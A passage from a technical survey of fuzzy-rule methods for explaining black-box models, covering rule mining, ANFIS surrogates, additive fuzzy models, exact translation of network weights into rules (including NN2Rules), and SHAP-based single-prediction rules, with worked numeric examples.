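The rules and their coverage figures both come from the test data. With about 1,500 test emails, a support of 0.001 amounts to one or two emails. At least seven of the 67 rules rest on about two emails each, and five of those seven have a confidence of exactly 1. Two emails picked at random would both be "not spam" more than a third of the time, and the search tries tens of thousands of combinations, so some of these five rules probably fit by chance. Identifying which ones would require testing them on new emails.

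It is also unclear whether the consequents are the networks' predictions or the true classes. The commentary on one phishing rule refers to what the model predicts, while the commentary on the spam rules is mostly about the emails. If the consequents are the true classes, the rules describe spam and phishing rather than the networks. The difference matters because the spam network misclassified 11% of its test emails and the phishing network 15% of its links.

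Anchors, a method that generates a separate rule for each prediction, produced 1,520 rules for the spam filter, of which 648 were distinct. For the phishing detector, it produced 548 distinct rules. Because the Anchors rules did not go through selection, the fairer comparison for spam is with the 342 rules mined before that step, not the 96 left after it. The same caveat applies to the 52 rules left for phishing. Mining the spam rules took 54 seconds and Anchors took 16 hours, although Anchors apparently used only one processor core.

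### Rules for a simulated robot

The third test used a simulated robot that had learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) to visit a red, a blue and a yellow box in that order. The search used all 18 of the robot's inputs, such as the position and apparent height of each box, and the actions it took in ten successful runs. The rules' consequents are those actions, so they are certainly the model's own outputs. The search found 1,250 rules, and selection kept 42 or 43 (the published counts differ).

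Three of the rules show that when the target box was out of view, the robot always turned left to look for the red or blue box and right to look for the yellow one. No importance ranking could have revealed this pattern.

Two more rules have the robot move forward when the blue or yellow box is the target and in view. These five rules account for about 80% of its steps. In the remaining steps, the red box was the target and in view, and the robot's behavior was more complicated.

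Selection kept so many other rules partly because it ranks them by confidence first. The forward rule for the yellow box has a confidence of 0.996. Four narrower rules, for a yellow box that looks tall, short, wide or narrow, have a confidence of 1, so they rank above it. If each step had picked the rule that covered the most remaining cases, the forward rule would have made the other four unnecessary.

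Another rule has the robot turn left whenever the blue box is the target and the red box is in view. This conflicts with the forward rule for the blue box if both boxes are in view. Both rules have a confidence of 1, so the robot can hardly have seen both boxes at once in the ten runs, probably because it had just reached the red box and was right up against it. The rules are a good record of what the robot did in those runs, but they don't determine what it would do if it saw both boxes. Because all ten runs were successful, the rules also can't explain the robot's failures.

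### Dropping conditions

Shorter rules can also shrink a rule base. One way to shorten them is to give each feature an extra label, "don't care", which every value satisfies fully. With three ordinary labels and "don't care", seven features allow $4^7$ = 16,384 possible "if" parts instead of $3^7$ = 2,187. The final rule base can still be much smaller, because one rule with ordinary labels on only two features covers the same label combinations as $3^5$ = 243 full-length rules.

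Aghaeipoor and colleagues use "don't care" labels in rules that explain neural networks. For each training case, they rank the features by their importance to the network's prediction. They write one rule with the top feature, one with the top two and one with the top three, and mark the other features in each rule "don't care".

Their method discards a rule if a shorter rule has the same class, uses only some of the same conditions, and has equal or higher confidence. In their example, "if $x_1$ is low and $x_5$ is high" has a confidence of 0.899. Adding "and $x_9$ is low" reduces this to 0.765, so the method discards the longer rule.

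Removing the longer rule can't change any prediction, because the method uses only the strongest rule to predict the class. The shorter rule always fires at least as strongly, since it multiplies fewer membership degrees, and its weight is at least as high, so the longer rule could never outscore it. If the method added up votes from all the rules instead, the longer rule would add to its class's total, and removing it could change a close result.

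The next step does lose information, because it keeps only the most confident rules, usually fewer than half. Aghaeipoor and colleagues apply it to each class separately so that rare classes keep some rules. For a breast cancer data set with 1,000 gene-expression features, they obtained about 30 rules, which had two antecedents on average and used about ten features in all.

On a second breast cancer data set, in which some classes were much rarer than others, two versions of the method had the highest fidelity with only two or three rules. Aghaeipoor and colleagues warn against trusting this result because the rules separated the classes poorly. A rule for the common class can match a network on most cases just because the network usually predicts that class.

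The rules take their classes from the training data, and the network supplies only the importance scores. On a synthetic XOR problem, the best version of the rules classified 96.5% of cases correctly but agreed with the network on only 93%, so it described the data better than it described the network.

Tekin shortens rules after generating them. The procedure removes antecedents one at a time from each rule with more than three, as long as the class stays the same and confidence drops by no more than 0.005. It merges rules that become identical. On average, this cut the number of antecedents per rule from 5.49 to 3.61 and the number of rules from 330 to 176, while fidelity changed by less than 0.003. Changing the tolerance made little difference. Stopping at four antecedents instead of three raised fidelity by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

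### Merging rules

Almost half of Tekin's rules disappeared because they became duplicates. Suppose three rules predict "yes" and have the same conditions on glucose, body-mass index and blood pressure, but one requires age to be low, one medium and one high. Without the age condition, they become a single rule. If the three had the same confidence, the vote does not change at all. Writing $m$ for the product of the three shared degrees, the old rules contributed

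$$m\,\mu_{\text{low}} + m\,\mu_{\text{medium}} + m\,\mu_{\text{high}} = m$$

because the degrees for age add up to 1. The new rule contributes $m$ as well. This works only if "and" is the product, as it is in Tekin's method.

When confidences differ, the merger may be incomplete. Suppose the three rules have equal support and confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88. The shortened rule would have a confidence of 0.893. The first two rules keep their age condition because dropping it would lower their confidence by 0.007, which is too much. The third rule loses its age condition because its confidence rises. There are still three rules, and young patients now get two "yes" votes instead of one. The tiny change in Tekin's fidelity figures suggests that such double counting seldom affects the result.

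Rules for neighbouring labels can also be merged without dropping the condition entirely. For example, "if glucose is medium then yes" and "if glucose is high then yes" can become "if glucose is not low then yes". Repeating such mergers reduces the 14 aircraft rules in the previous section to a single condition.

*Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization* applies the same idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. It builds rules around prototypes, which are typical situations that each lead to an action. The method merges neighbouring prototypes that lead to the same action into a larger region called a "MegaCloud". This greatly reduces the number of rules, but a MegaCloud may have no short description in words.

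### Choosing rules with a genetic algorithm

Selecting rules in order of confidence never revises earlier choices, so it can miss a group of rules that work well together. Trying every group is impossible, since 176 rules have about $10^{53}$ subsets.

A genetic algorithm searches part of this space. It represents each subset as a string of 176 ones and zeros, with a 1 for each rule kept. It starts with many random strings, scores them, combines parts of the better ones, flips a few digits at random, and repeats. *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2019) traces the combination of genetic algorithms and fuzzy rules to the early 1990s. In one of the first versions, by Thrift, each string held a whole rule base and a zero meant "no rule", so the search also determined the number of rules. Other versions adjust the labels at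 the same time, but Fernandez and colleagues note that the larger search space makes learning slower and harder.

The score has to balance two aims, few errors and few rules. The simplest way is to combine them into one number, for instance by deciding how many extra rules to accept for one more percentage point of agreement. A multi-objective algorithm avoids this decision. It looks for every subset where fewer errors would require more rules, and fewer rules would mean more errors. These subsets form a Pareto front, from which the analyst chooses a compromise.

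The spam rules can illustrate such a front, although no genetic algorithm produced them. Six ways of scoring features and ten confidence thresholds gave 60 lists of rules. One list has 114 rules and covers 64.6% of the emails, so the list with 67 rules and 79.7% coverage beats it on both counts. Eliminating all such lists leaves 14 different compromises, including these:

| Rules | Coverage |
|---|---|
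| 35 | 27.9% |
| 62 | 53.5% |
| 67 | 79.7% |
| 90 | 89.1% |
| 96 | 92.4% |
| 128 | 96.7% |
| 139 | 97.2% |

An analyst willing to read two more rules for each extra percentage point of coverage would choose the 67-rule list, and one willing to read five more would choose the 96-rule list. A single score that combines coverage and rule count at a fixed exchange rate would never select the 90-rule list, because one of the other two always scores better. A front still includes the 90-rule list, which might suit someone who needs at least 85% coverage with as few rules as possible.

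For a surrogate, error has to mean disagreement with the black-box model. The chosen subset of rules also needs checking on fresh cases, because a search through thousands of subsets can easily find one that happens to fit the cases it was scored on. Much of the genetic work concerns classifiers that learn from true classes. *Gradient-based Learning of Simple yet Accurate Rule-based Classifiers* (2025) also studies such classifiers, but replaces the genetic search with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. It compares the two approaches on 40 data sets and obtains compact rule bases that use far fewer conditions than other rule-based methods. Tekin proposes genetic selection as future work, aiming to remove at least half of the rules without a measurable loss of fidelity.

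### Four rules, or only the strongest

Tekin tested two simpler ways of compressing the rules, using random forests as the black-box models. The first was to find a small subset of rules that together covered 95% of the cases. The median was four rules per data set, with a range of 1 to 28. Average fidelity was 0.873, compared with about 0.90 for the full rule bases.

This is a large reduction, but part of it may be due to how common one class is. On the data set that needed a single rule, that rule gives practically every case the same class, so its fidelity is roughly the share of cases for which the forest predicts that class. In Tekin's data on credit card defaults, for example, 78% of cases belong to one class. A rule that always predicted that class would probably match the forest most of the time, but it would not show which customers the forest expects to default.

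The second test kept all the rules but let only the strongest one decide each case. Average fidelity was 0.892, about 99% of the full vote's fidelity. With the three strongest rules, that share was 99.3%. About 27 rules fire for a typical case, so a reader can usually look at one rule instead of 27 to see why a patient got a certain result.

A single rule does not describe the model, because the strongest rule differs from case to case. For example, glucose and body-mass index give nine possible rules. A patient whose glucose is exactly at the peak of "low" and whose body-mass index is exactly at the peak of "high" satisfies the low-high rule fully and every other rule to degree 0. Each of the other eight rules is likewise the only one that some other patient satisfies, so all nine are needed. If only one rule remained, it would give every patient the same class.

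The 99% is also a ratio of two fidelity scores, not the share of cases on which the two methods agree. The strongest rule and the full vote could differ on several percent of cases and still have nearly equal fidelity, if each was right about equally often in those cases. They tend to differ where labels overlap, as with the second patient in the first section, whose strongest rule predicted "no" although the vote favoured "yes".

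## Neuro-fuzzy systems and rules read from network weights

The methods so far set the labels first and then derive the rules from cases. A neuro-fuzzy system adjusts labels and rules together, using the gradient methods that train neural networks. If it is trained to reproduce a black-box model's outputs, it is a surrogate for that model. Other methods derive rules directly from a trained network's weights without this fitting, sometimes with no loss of fidelity. In both cases, the words in the rules can lose their ordinary meaning.

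### The five layers of ANFIS

Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, arranged a TSK rule base as a network, so that training could adjust every number in it. The name stands for "adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system". Its five layers carry out these steps:

1. Compute the degree to which each input belongs to each label.
2. Multiply the degrees in each rule to get its firing strength.
3. Divide each firing strength by the total for all rules.
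4. Compute each rule's linear consequent and multiply it by the normalised firing strength.
5. Add up the results.

With two inputs, the output is

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_r \bar w_r(x)\,(p_r x_1 + q_r x_2 + t_r), \qquad \bar w_r(x) = \frac{w_r(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

where $w_r$ is the firing strength of rule $r$, and $p_r$, $q_r$ and $t_r$ are its coefficients.

Gradient methods work best with smooth curves, so ANFIS usually replaces triangles with bells:

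$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \left|\frac{x-c}{a}\right|^{2b}}$$

The bell peaks at $c$ and falls to 0.5 at a distance $a$ from the peak, and $b$ sets how steeply it falls. The patient from the first section has a glucose reading of 130 and a body-mass index of 34, and in this example each feature has only the labels "medium" and "high". The glucose bells peak at 120 and 160 with $a = 20$, the body-mass index bells peak at 28 and 36 with $a = 4$, and $b$ is 2 for all four bells. The consequents evaluate to the same values as in the first section's TSK example.

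| Glucose | Body-mass index | Firing strength | Normalised | Consequent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | medium | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| medium | high | 0.886 | 0.724 | 0.5 | 0.362 |
| high | medium | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| high | high | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.8 | 0.102 |

The predicted risk is 0.50. Normalising matters here because the firing strengths add up to 1.22. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, mention a version that needs less computation because it skips normalising, but warn that the labels can then lose their meaning unless the firing strengths add up to nearly 1. Without normalising, widening the range a label covers can raise the output, so training may widen it even if the word no longer fits.

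### Training, and what makes it a surrogate

This small system has 24 adjustable numbers, three for each of its four labels and three for each of its four rules. Jang's hybrid procedure alternates between adjusting the two groups.

In the forward pass, the labels stay fixed. The output is then a linear function of the 12 rule coefficients $\theta$, so ordinary least squares finds the best values in one calculation:

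$$\theta^* = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top y$$

Each row of $A$ holds one case's normalised firing strengths and their products with the inputs, and $y$ holds the targets. In the backward pass, the program keeps the coefficients fixed and calculates how the error would change with each label's $a$, $b$ and $c$. It moves each of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then starts again. Jang and Sun report that this generally takes much less time than using gradients for all the parameters.

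To turn ANFIS into a surrogate, the analyst fills $y$ with the black-box model's outputs instead of the recorded values and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Suppose the black-box model gives the patient above a risk of 0.60, so the system's 0.50 is too low. The rules for high glucose have the larger consequents, so the backward pass can raise the output by increasing the membership of this patient's glucose in "high". For example, moving the peak of "high" from 160 to 150 would raise the output to 0.56.

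If the black-box model is a classifier, its predicted probabilities make better targets than its classes, because they also show how close each case is to the boundary. But a linear consequent can produce a "probability" above 1 for a patient with extreme input values. Fitting the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converting the result back to a probability avoids this. The fit then minimises error in the log odds rather than the probability, so it gives more weight to cases where the model is nearly certain.

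A flexible surrogate can match the model on the training cases yet differ from it between those cases. *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, a MATLAB manual page from MathWorks, recommends testing the system on separate validation data and keeping the label parameters that give the lowest error there. For a surrogate, that error must also be measured against the model's outputs.

The number of rules is a harder limit. A full grid with seven features and three labels per feature has 2,187 rules. Each rule would need eight coefficients, for a total of 17,496. Jang and Sun consider even 1,024 rules prohibitively many, the number produced by two labels on each of ten inputs. They suggest dividing the inputs with a decision tree, or placing rules only where there are data, but note that the labels produced by a tree usually have no clear meaning.

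### What linear consequents hide

Linear consequents suit numeric outputs because a rule can follow a slope, whereas a rule with a class or a word after "then" has one output for its whole region. (The section on fidelity shows how much this costs grid rules.) Suppose a model's output is $x^2$ for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two triangular labels, "low" and "high", peak at the two ends. With a fixed number after "then", two rules can produce only a straight line, which explains at most 94% of the variance. With linear consequents, they can match the model exactly:

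- If $x$ is low, then the output is 0.
- If $x$ is high, then the output is $x$.

The degrees are $1-x$ and $x$, so the weighted average is $(1-x)\cdot 0 + x \cdot x = x^2$. But these two rules match it exactly as well:

- If $x$ is low, then the output is $-x$.
- If $x$ is high, then the output is 1.

This time the average is $(1-x)(-x) + x = x^2$. A reader of the second version would conclude that the output falls as $x$ rises through the low range, although it rises everywhere. The coefficients in a TSK rule therefore need not describe how the model behaves where that rule applies. Only the blend of all the rules has to be right, and training does not favor the version that reads correctly.

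Analysts who want to read the slopes should compute them from the complete system, for example by raising glucose one unit and recording the change in output. They can also fit each rule separately to the cases that match it best, which makes each formula a fair local description but usually reduces fidelity somewhat.

### How labels drift

The error formula does not include the words, so the program cannot detect when training makes them misleading. If training swapped the peaks of "low" and "medium" along with the matching consequents, every prediction would stay the same, although "low" would now stand for higher readings than "medium".

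Overlap is more common. Suppose two Gaussian labels end up with peaks at 118 and 122, each with a spread of 30. A reading of 130 belongs to the first to degree 0.92 and to the second to degree 0.97. No pair of words could describe this difference to a reader. The two labels can still lower the error, because nearly identical labels with very different consequents allow fine corrections to the output.

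The simplest safeguard is to leave the labels where the analyst placed them. Jang and Sun list a training option that fixes all the nonlinear parameters and fits only the consequents, in a single pass of least squares. This keeps the labels' meaning but gives up the benefit of moving them. Another option is to let each peak move only within limits, such as halfway to its original neighbours.

Gökmen, Güven and Kumbasar (2025), in *FAME*, build the order into the parameters. Each of their labels is a Gaussian curve with a peak $c_p$ and separate spreads on the left and right. Neighbouring labels share the spread between them, and that spread also fixes the distance between their peaks:

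$$\sigma^{\text{right}}_p = \sigma^{\text{left}}_{p+1}, \qquad c_{p+1} = c_p + 4\,\sigma^{\text{right}}_p$$

The program takes the absolute value of every spread to keep it positive, so each label must peak at a higher value than the one before it. A Gaussian falls to 0.0003 four spreads from its peak, so in practice at most two labels apply to any value.

The glucose membership functions peak at 80, 120 and 160, each with a spread of 10. "Medium" and "high" cross at 140, where each has a degree of only 0.14, well below the usual minimum of 0.5. Normalising raises both to 0.5 at that point but makes the transition steep, with the share of "medium" dropping from 0.88 at 135 to 0.12 at 145. Most readings therefore belong almost entirely to one label.

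The constraint also doesn't keep the labels in place. If training widened the gap between "low" and "medium" from 40 to 48, "medium" would move to 128 and "high" to 168. Gökmen and colleagues found that some labels ended up outside the range of the data, which they count as a simplification because fewer rules remain in use. The rule list does get shorter, but if only the lowest two of five labels stayed within the range, "very low" and "low" would have to cover every value. The analyst should wait until training is finished to name the labels.

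### Adding up single-feature systems

An additive model avoids exponential growth in the number of rules by giving each input its own fuzzy system and adding up their outputs. With five labels per feature, 19 features need 95 rules, each with one antecedent. A reader can plot each feature's total effect as a single curve, which also solves the problem of misleading slopes.

Gökmen and colleagues call their unconstrained version FAM (fuzzy additive model) and the version with ordered labels FAME. Both normally begin by combining the features into two, four or eight weighted sums. Only the "vanilla" versions work on the original features. The table gives the average test error over ten runs, in standard deviations of the target, so always predicting the mean would score about 1. The first column of results is for five rules that each use all the features.

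| Data set | Multi-feature rules | Vanilla FAM | Vanilla FAME | FAME with mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.653 |
| AIDS | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Boston Housing | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.431 | 0.449 |
| Parkinson's motor scores | 0.650 | 0.797 | 0.810 | 0.448 |
| White Wine | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.807 |
| Concrete Strength | 0.360 | 0.369 | 0.389 | 0.390 |

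Vanilla FAME, which keeps the labels in order, has a higher error than vanilla FAM on all six data sets, but only by 0.012 on average. Mixing the features makes a large difference on the Parkinson's scores and a small one on the other data sets. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the last column gives the best of three sizes, apparently chosen using the same test scores.

The improvement on the Parkinson's data comes with less readable rules. An antecedent such as "if $z_1$ is low" now refers to a weighted sum of 19 measurements, and "low" doesn't describe any one of them. Readable rules require the vanilla version, which has an error of 0.810 and explains about a third of the variance instead of four fifths.

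Vanilla additive systems also can't represent interactions. For the model $\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2) + 0.6x_3$ from the section on choosing features, they could explain at most 26.5% of the variance, even with all three features, because a sum of separate curves can't reproduce any part of XOR. Gökmen and colleagues trained on recorded values, so their results measure accuracy, not fidelity.

### A fuzzy last stage for image networks

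Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023), in *DCNFIS*, change the black-box model itself. They replace the last layers of an image-recognition network with a modified ANFIS and train the two parts together. On five image collections, including the large ImageNet benchmark, the combined systems were at least as accurate as the four types of network they were built from.

There is one rule per class. To keep training stable, the design adds the logarithm of the firing strength to the linear consequent instead of multiplying the two. After the usual conversion to probabilities, the weight of class $i$ is

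$$w_i \, e^{L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the value of the linear consequent. A picture that fits one rule to degree 0.9 and another to degree 0.1 can therefore still get the second rule's class, for instance if the linear values are 0 and 3, because $0.1 \times e^3$ is about 2. The "if" part alone does not account for the answer.

The rules are also unreadable, because their conditions refer to features inside the network. Yeganejou and colleagues therefore explain each rule with the most central of the pictures that match it, and highlight the areas of that picture that influenced the result. The fuzzy rules organise the explanation, which the reader sees as a picture rather than a sentence.

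### What access to the model allows

*Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) sorts explanation methods by the access they require. A network's creator can redesign it, as in DCNFIS. Someone who downloads a finished network can read its weights. A customer who sends inputs to a company's server and gets predictions back can only imitate the model, which is enough to build an ANFIS surrogate or Tekin's rules.

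Researchers on rule extraction call methods "pedagogical" if they use only inputs and outputs, "decompositional" if they derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them, and "eclectic" if they use information from inside the network but derive rules that link inputs directly to outputs. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules with sharp conditions and found that most of the methods suit only shallow networks.

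### A hidden unit as a fuzzy rule

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, answered the question in their title by translating a network into fuzzy rules. The translation depends on a property of the logistic function, a common choice for the output of a hidden unit at the time:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Define an operator that combines two degrees between 0 and 1:

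$$a * b = \frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b) + ab}$$

The odds of a degree $a$ are $a/(1-a)$, and the definition makes the odds of $a*b$ equal to the odds of $a$ times the odds of $b$. The odds of $s(x)$ are $e^x$. Since $e^x e^y = e^{x+y}$, it follows that

$$s(x+y) = s(x) * s(y)$$

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies $s$. The identity splits the result into one degree for each input. Take an invented unit that computes $s(0.05 \times \text{glucose} + 0.25 \times \text{body-mass index} - 15)$. This equals

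$$s\bigl(0.05\,(\text{glucose} - 140)\bigr) * s\bigl(0.25\,(\text{body-mass index} - 32)\bigr)$$

because $0.05 \times 140 + 0.25 \times 32 = 15$. Each factor is a membership function that rises smoothly through 0.5, at a glucose reading of 140 and a body-mass index of 32. The unit is therefore exactly the "if" part of a rule with the conditions "glucose is above about 140" and "body-mass index is above about 32", joined by $*$. Its "then" part is the unit's weight in the output layer, which the network multiplies by the firing strength and adds to the total. A network with one hidden layer becomes as many rules as it has hidden units, with a fidelity of 100%.

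The difficulty is how to read $*$. The table compares it with the minimum and the maximum, the standard versions of "and" and "or".

| Glucose | Body-mass index | Degrees | Minimum | Maximum | $*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 36 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 120 | 28 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 130 | 34 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

When $*$ combines two degrees above 0.5, they strengthen each other. Two below 0.5 weaken each other, and degrees on opposite sides of 0.5 offset each other. The result can therefore exceed the smaller degree, which "and" never allows, or fall below the larger one, which "or" never allows. The operator satisfies every condition for a t-norm except that combining a degree with 1 must leave it unchanged; for $*$, the value that leaves a degree unchanged is 0.5. People weigh evidence for and against something in this way, so the operator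 isn't unnatural. But no short word expresses it, and a reader who takes it for "and" will misjudge the rule.

The thresholds are also arbitrary. Since $0.05 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 40$ is also 15, the same unit can be written with the conditions "glucose is above about 100" and "body-mass index is above about 40". The predictions stay the same, but a doctor would interpret the two rules quite differently. The network determines only the weights and the total of 15, not the individual thresholds.

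Each rule has a condition on every input, so a network with 57 inputs and 20 hidden units would give 20 rules and 1,140 conditions. Removing conditions with small weights shortens the rules, but they are then no longer exactly equal to the network. In a network with several hidden layers, the rules for the later layers have conditions on other hidden units instead of on features a reader would recognise.

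Most newer networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. No operator can do for ReLUs what $*$ does for the logistic function, which is to compute the output for a sum from the outputs for its terms. Applying a ReLU to each number in (−1, 3) and (−2, 3) gives (0, 3) for both pairs, but applying it to their sums gives 2 and 1. The operator would have to return both 2 and 1 for the same inputs, 0 and 3.

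### Radial-basis networks

In a radial-basis network, each hidden unit has a centre and responds according to how close the input is to it. Jang and Sun note that such a network is equivalent to a TSK system with constant consequents "under certain minor constraints". The algebra shows where constraints are needed. With two features, the product of two Gaussian memberships with the same spread is

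$$e^{-(x_1-c_1)^2/2\sigma^2} \cdot e^{-(x_2-c_2)^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-\lVert x-c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the firing strength of a fuzzy rule, and the right side is the response of a hidden unit. The two systems match only if there is one rule per hidden unit and each rule has a constant after "then". The rules must use the product as "and", and their labels must be Gaussian, with the same spread on every feature within a rule. Both systems must also combine their outputs in the same way, by a weighted sum or a weighted average.

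These rules are easier to read than those of Benítez and colleagues because "and" has its ordinary meaning. A rule might begin "if glucose is about 131 and body-mass index is about 33.5". However, every rule has its own centre, so 30 hidden units give 30 different labels for glucose and no shared label such as "high". Because the spreads are equal, the features also need rescaling first, since a difference of ten units is small for glucose but large for body-mass index. The rules are best understood as a list of typical patients, each with an output that applies to similar patients.

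### The cost of exact rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, translate a network exactly into ordinary rules with sharp conditions. Their method accepts ReLUs but requires every input to be a category, so numeric features must first be divided into ranges. They illustrate it with a small network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). One hidden unit computes

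$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if not. A yellow tomato gives at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the unit is off whatever the size. One condition is enough, and the program doesn't need to check the sizes separately. For a red tomato, the total is never negative, so the unit simply passes it on. Within each of these two groups, the unit is a linear function of the inputs. The program repeats this for each unit, combines the groups layer by layer, and ends with "ripe" for red tomatoes that are medium or big.

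Lal and Mithal tested the method on four data sets with six to nine features, using networks with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. The rules describe the cases predicted to be positive, and all other cases are classified as negative. The shortened lists keep only rules that match at least one training case.

| Data set | Possible combinations | Exact rules | Shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity of a decision tree |
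|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The decision tree is a surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. On Adult Income, gaining the last 0.8 percentage points of fidelity takes 23 times as many rules. The exact list is seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that part of this length comes from the method, which considers the features in a fixed order and so splits some rules into several narrower ones.

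The exact rules matter most for the network's mistakes. On Adult Income, the decision tree gave the same wrong answer as the network for 85.5% of the network's test errors, and the shortened list did so for 98.2%. On Nursery, the tree matched 87.5% of the errors and the shortened list only 53.1%, although their overall fidelity was almost equal. The Nursery percentages are consistent with 28 and 17 of 32 errors. Some of the network's mistakes occur on input combinations missing from its training data, so deleting rules that no training case matches can remove the rules that cover those mistakes. An auditor looking for mistakes should keep those rules, or at least search them by computer before discarding them.

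An exact translation of a network into rules has to keep the network's complexity, either in the individual rules or in their number. Benítez and colleagues' translation would turn a first hidden layer of six logistic units into six rules that would be hard to put into words. Lal and Mithal's rules are easy to put into words, but there are thousands of them for a network with nine hidden units.

### Importance scores from inside the network

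Aghaeipoor and colleagues, whose "don't care" labels are described in the previous section, take only importance scores from inside the network. They trained networks with three hidden layers, with up to 256 units in the first, and compared three methods of scoring every feature for every training case. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the case. DeepLIFT compares the units' activity for the case with their activity for a reference input, and gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values. They also tested two ways of combining all three methods.

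The method ranks the features from the most positive score to the most negative. A positive score means that the feature raised the probability of the class in question, so the rule's conditions favour that class rather than just being influential. The consequents, however, are the true classes. If the scores refer to the network's prediction, the rule for a misclassified case therefore combines conditions that favour the predicted class with the name of the true class.

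Scores from inside the network can find interactions that single-feature scores such as Tekin's miss, because a network that has learned XOR is sensitive to both features in every case. For one network trained on the previous section's XOR problem, which had two relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, the method produced only five rules. The three most confident rules described the XOR pattern using the two relevant features.

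Besides XOR and the two breast cancer sets, the tests covered two data sets from particle physics and one on recognising the 26 capital letters. On the physics set MiniBooNE, the rules used about 18 of the 50 features. Aghaeipoor and colleagues compared their rules with those of ECLAIRE, a decompositional method that produces sharp conditions. Four of their five versions needed significantly fewer rules than ECLAIRE. Fidelity did not differ significantly, and they conclude that all the methods are equally faithful, but a test on only six data sets could easily miss a real difference.

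The choice of scoring method also made little difference. This suggests that a customer of a prediction server could use the same approach with SHAP values estimated only from inputs and outputs. However, the comparison did not test this, because all three of its methods needed access to the network.

A final experiment used adversarial inputs, which are cases altered slightly to fool the network. The rules lost less accuracy than the network did, which Aghaeipoor and colleagues present as an advantage. This is an advantage if the rules replace the network as a classifier, but it is a drawback if they are meant to explain the network, because they no longer describe what it does when they classify an input correctly and the network doesn't.

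## Writing a rule for a single prediction

A rule base describes a model's behavior for every input, but a doctor discussing one patient may only want the reason for that patient's result. An analyst can translate the patient's SHAP values into a rule, or fit a few fuzzy rules to the model's predictions for artificial patients similar to the real one.

### From SHAP values to a sentence

SHAP-Rule, whose seven labels appeared in the section on partitions, translates SHAP values directly. Khalyasmaa and colleagues build each rule in five steps.

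1. Compute the SHAP values $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ for the prediction.
2. Turn them into weights that add up to 1: $w_j = |\phi_j| / \sum_i |\phi_i|$.
3. Keep the features with the largest weights, up to a cumulative threshold (0.8 in the experiments) and a cap (four features).
4. Replace the value of each kept feature with its label.
5. Join these conditions with "and", and put the model's prediction after "then".

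For one patient in the diabetes data, glucose has a weight of 0.582, the number of pregnancies 0.119 and body-mass index 0.109. The first two add up to 0.701 and the third brings the total to 0.810, so the rule has three conditions and leaves out the other five features. The table shows the weights with their original signs, along with the conditions that Anchors found for the same patient.

| Feature | Value | Signed weight | SHAP-Rule | Anchors |
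|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 162 | −0.582 | above average | above 140 |
| Pregnancies | 10 | −0.119 | above average | above 6 |
| Body-mass index | 27.7 | +0.109 | below average | above 27.5 |

The model predicts diabetes for this patient. A glucose reading of 162 should raise the risk, so the negative values presumably count towards diabetes and the positive one, for the patient's fairly low body-mass index, counts against it. Step 2 discards the signs, so the rule lists all three conditions as if they all supported the prediction. A doctor could conclude that a low body-mass index contributes to diabetes.

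The Anchors rule gives the opposite impression because it requires a body-mass index above 27.5, and this patient's is only just above that. SHAP-Rule could avoid the problem by keeping the signs and producing the rule "diabetes, because glucose and pregnancies are above average, although body-mass index is below average".

The labels can also mislead. In one example, the rule describes a power transformer's acetylene reading of 582 as "average", although acetylene has the second-largest weight in the prediction that the transformer is in a bad state. The procedure adds labels outwards from the median and stops when two neighbouring points coincide. If at least three quarters of the transformers have no acetylene, the median and the upper quartile are both zero, so "average" is the highest label available. That probably happened here, since the Anchors rule for this transformer includes the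 condition "acetylene above 0". Khalyasmaa and colleagues suggest a separate label for zero in such columns.

### Activation strength

Each rule also gets an activation strength, which is supposed to combine the importance of the features with how well their labels fit. The version that fits both the published formula and the published results has one minus the weight as its exponent:

$$\alpha = \prod_{j=1}^{q} \mu_j(x_j)^{1-w_j}$$

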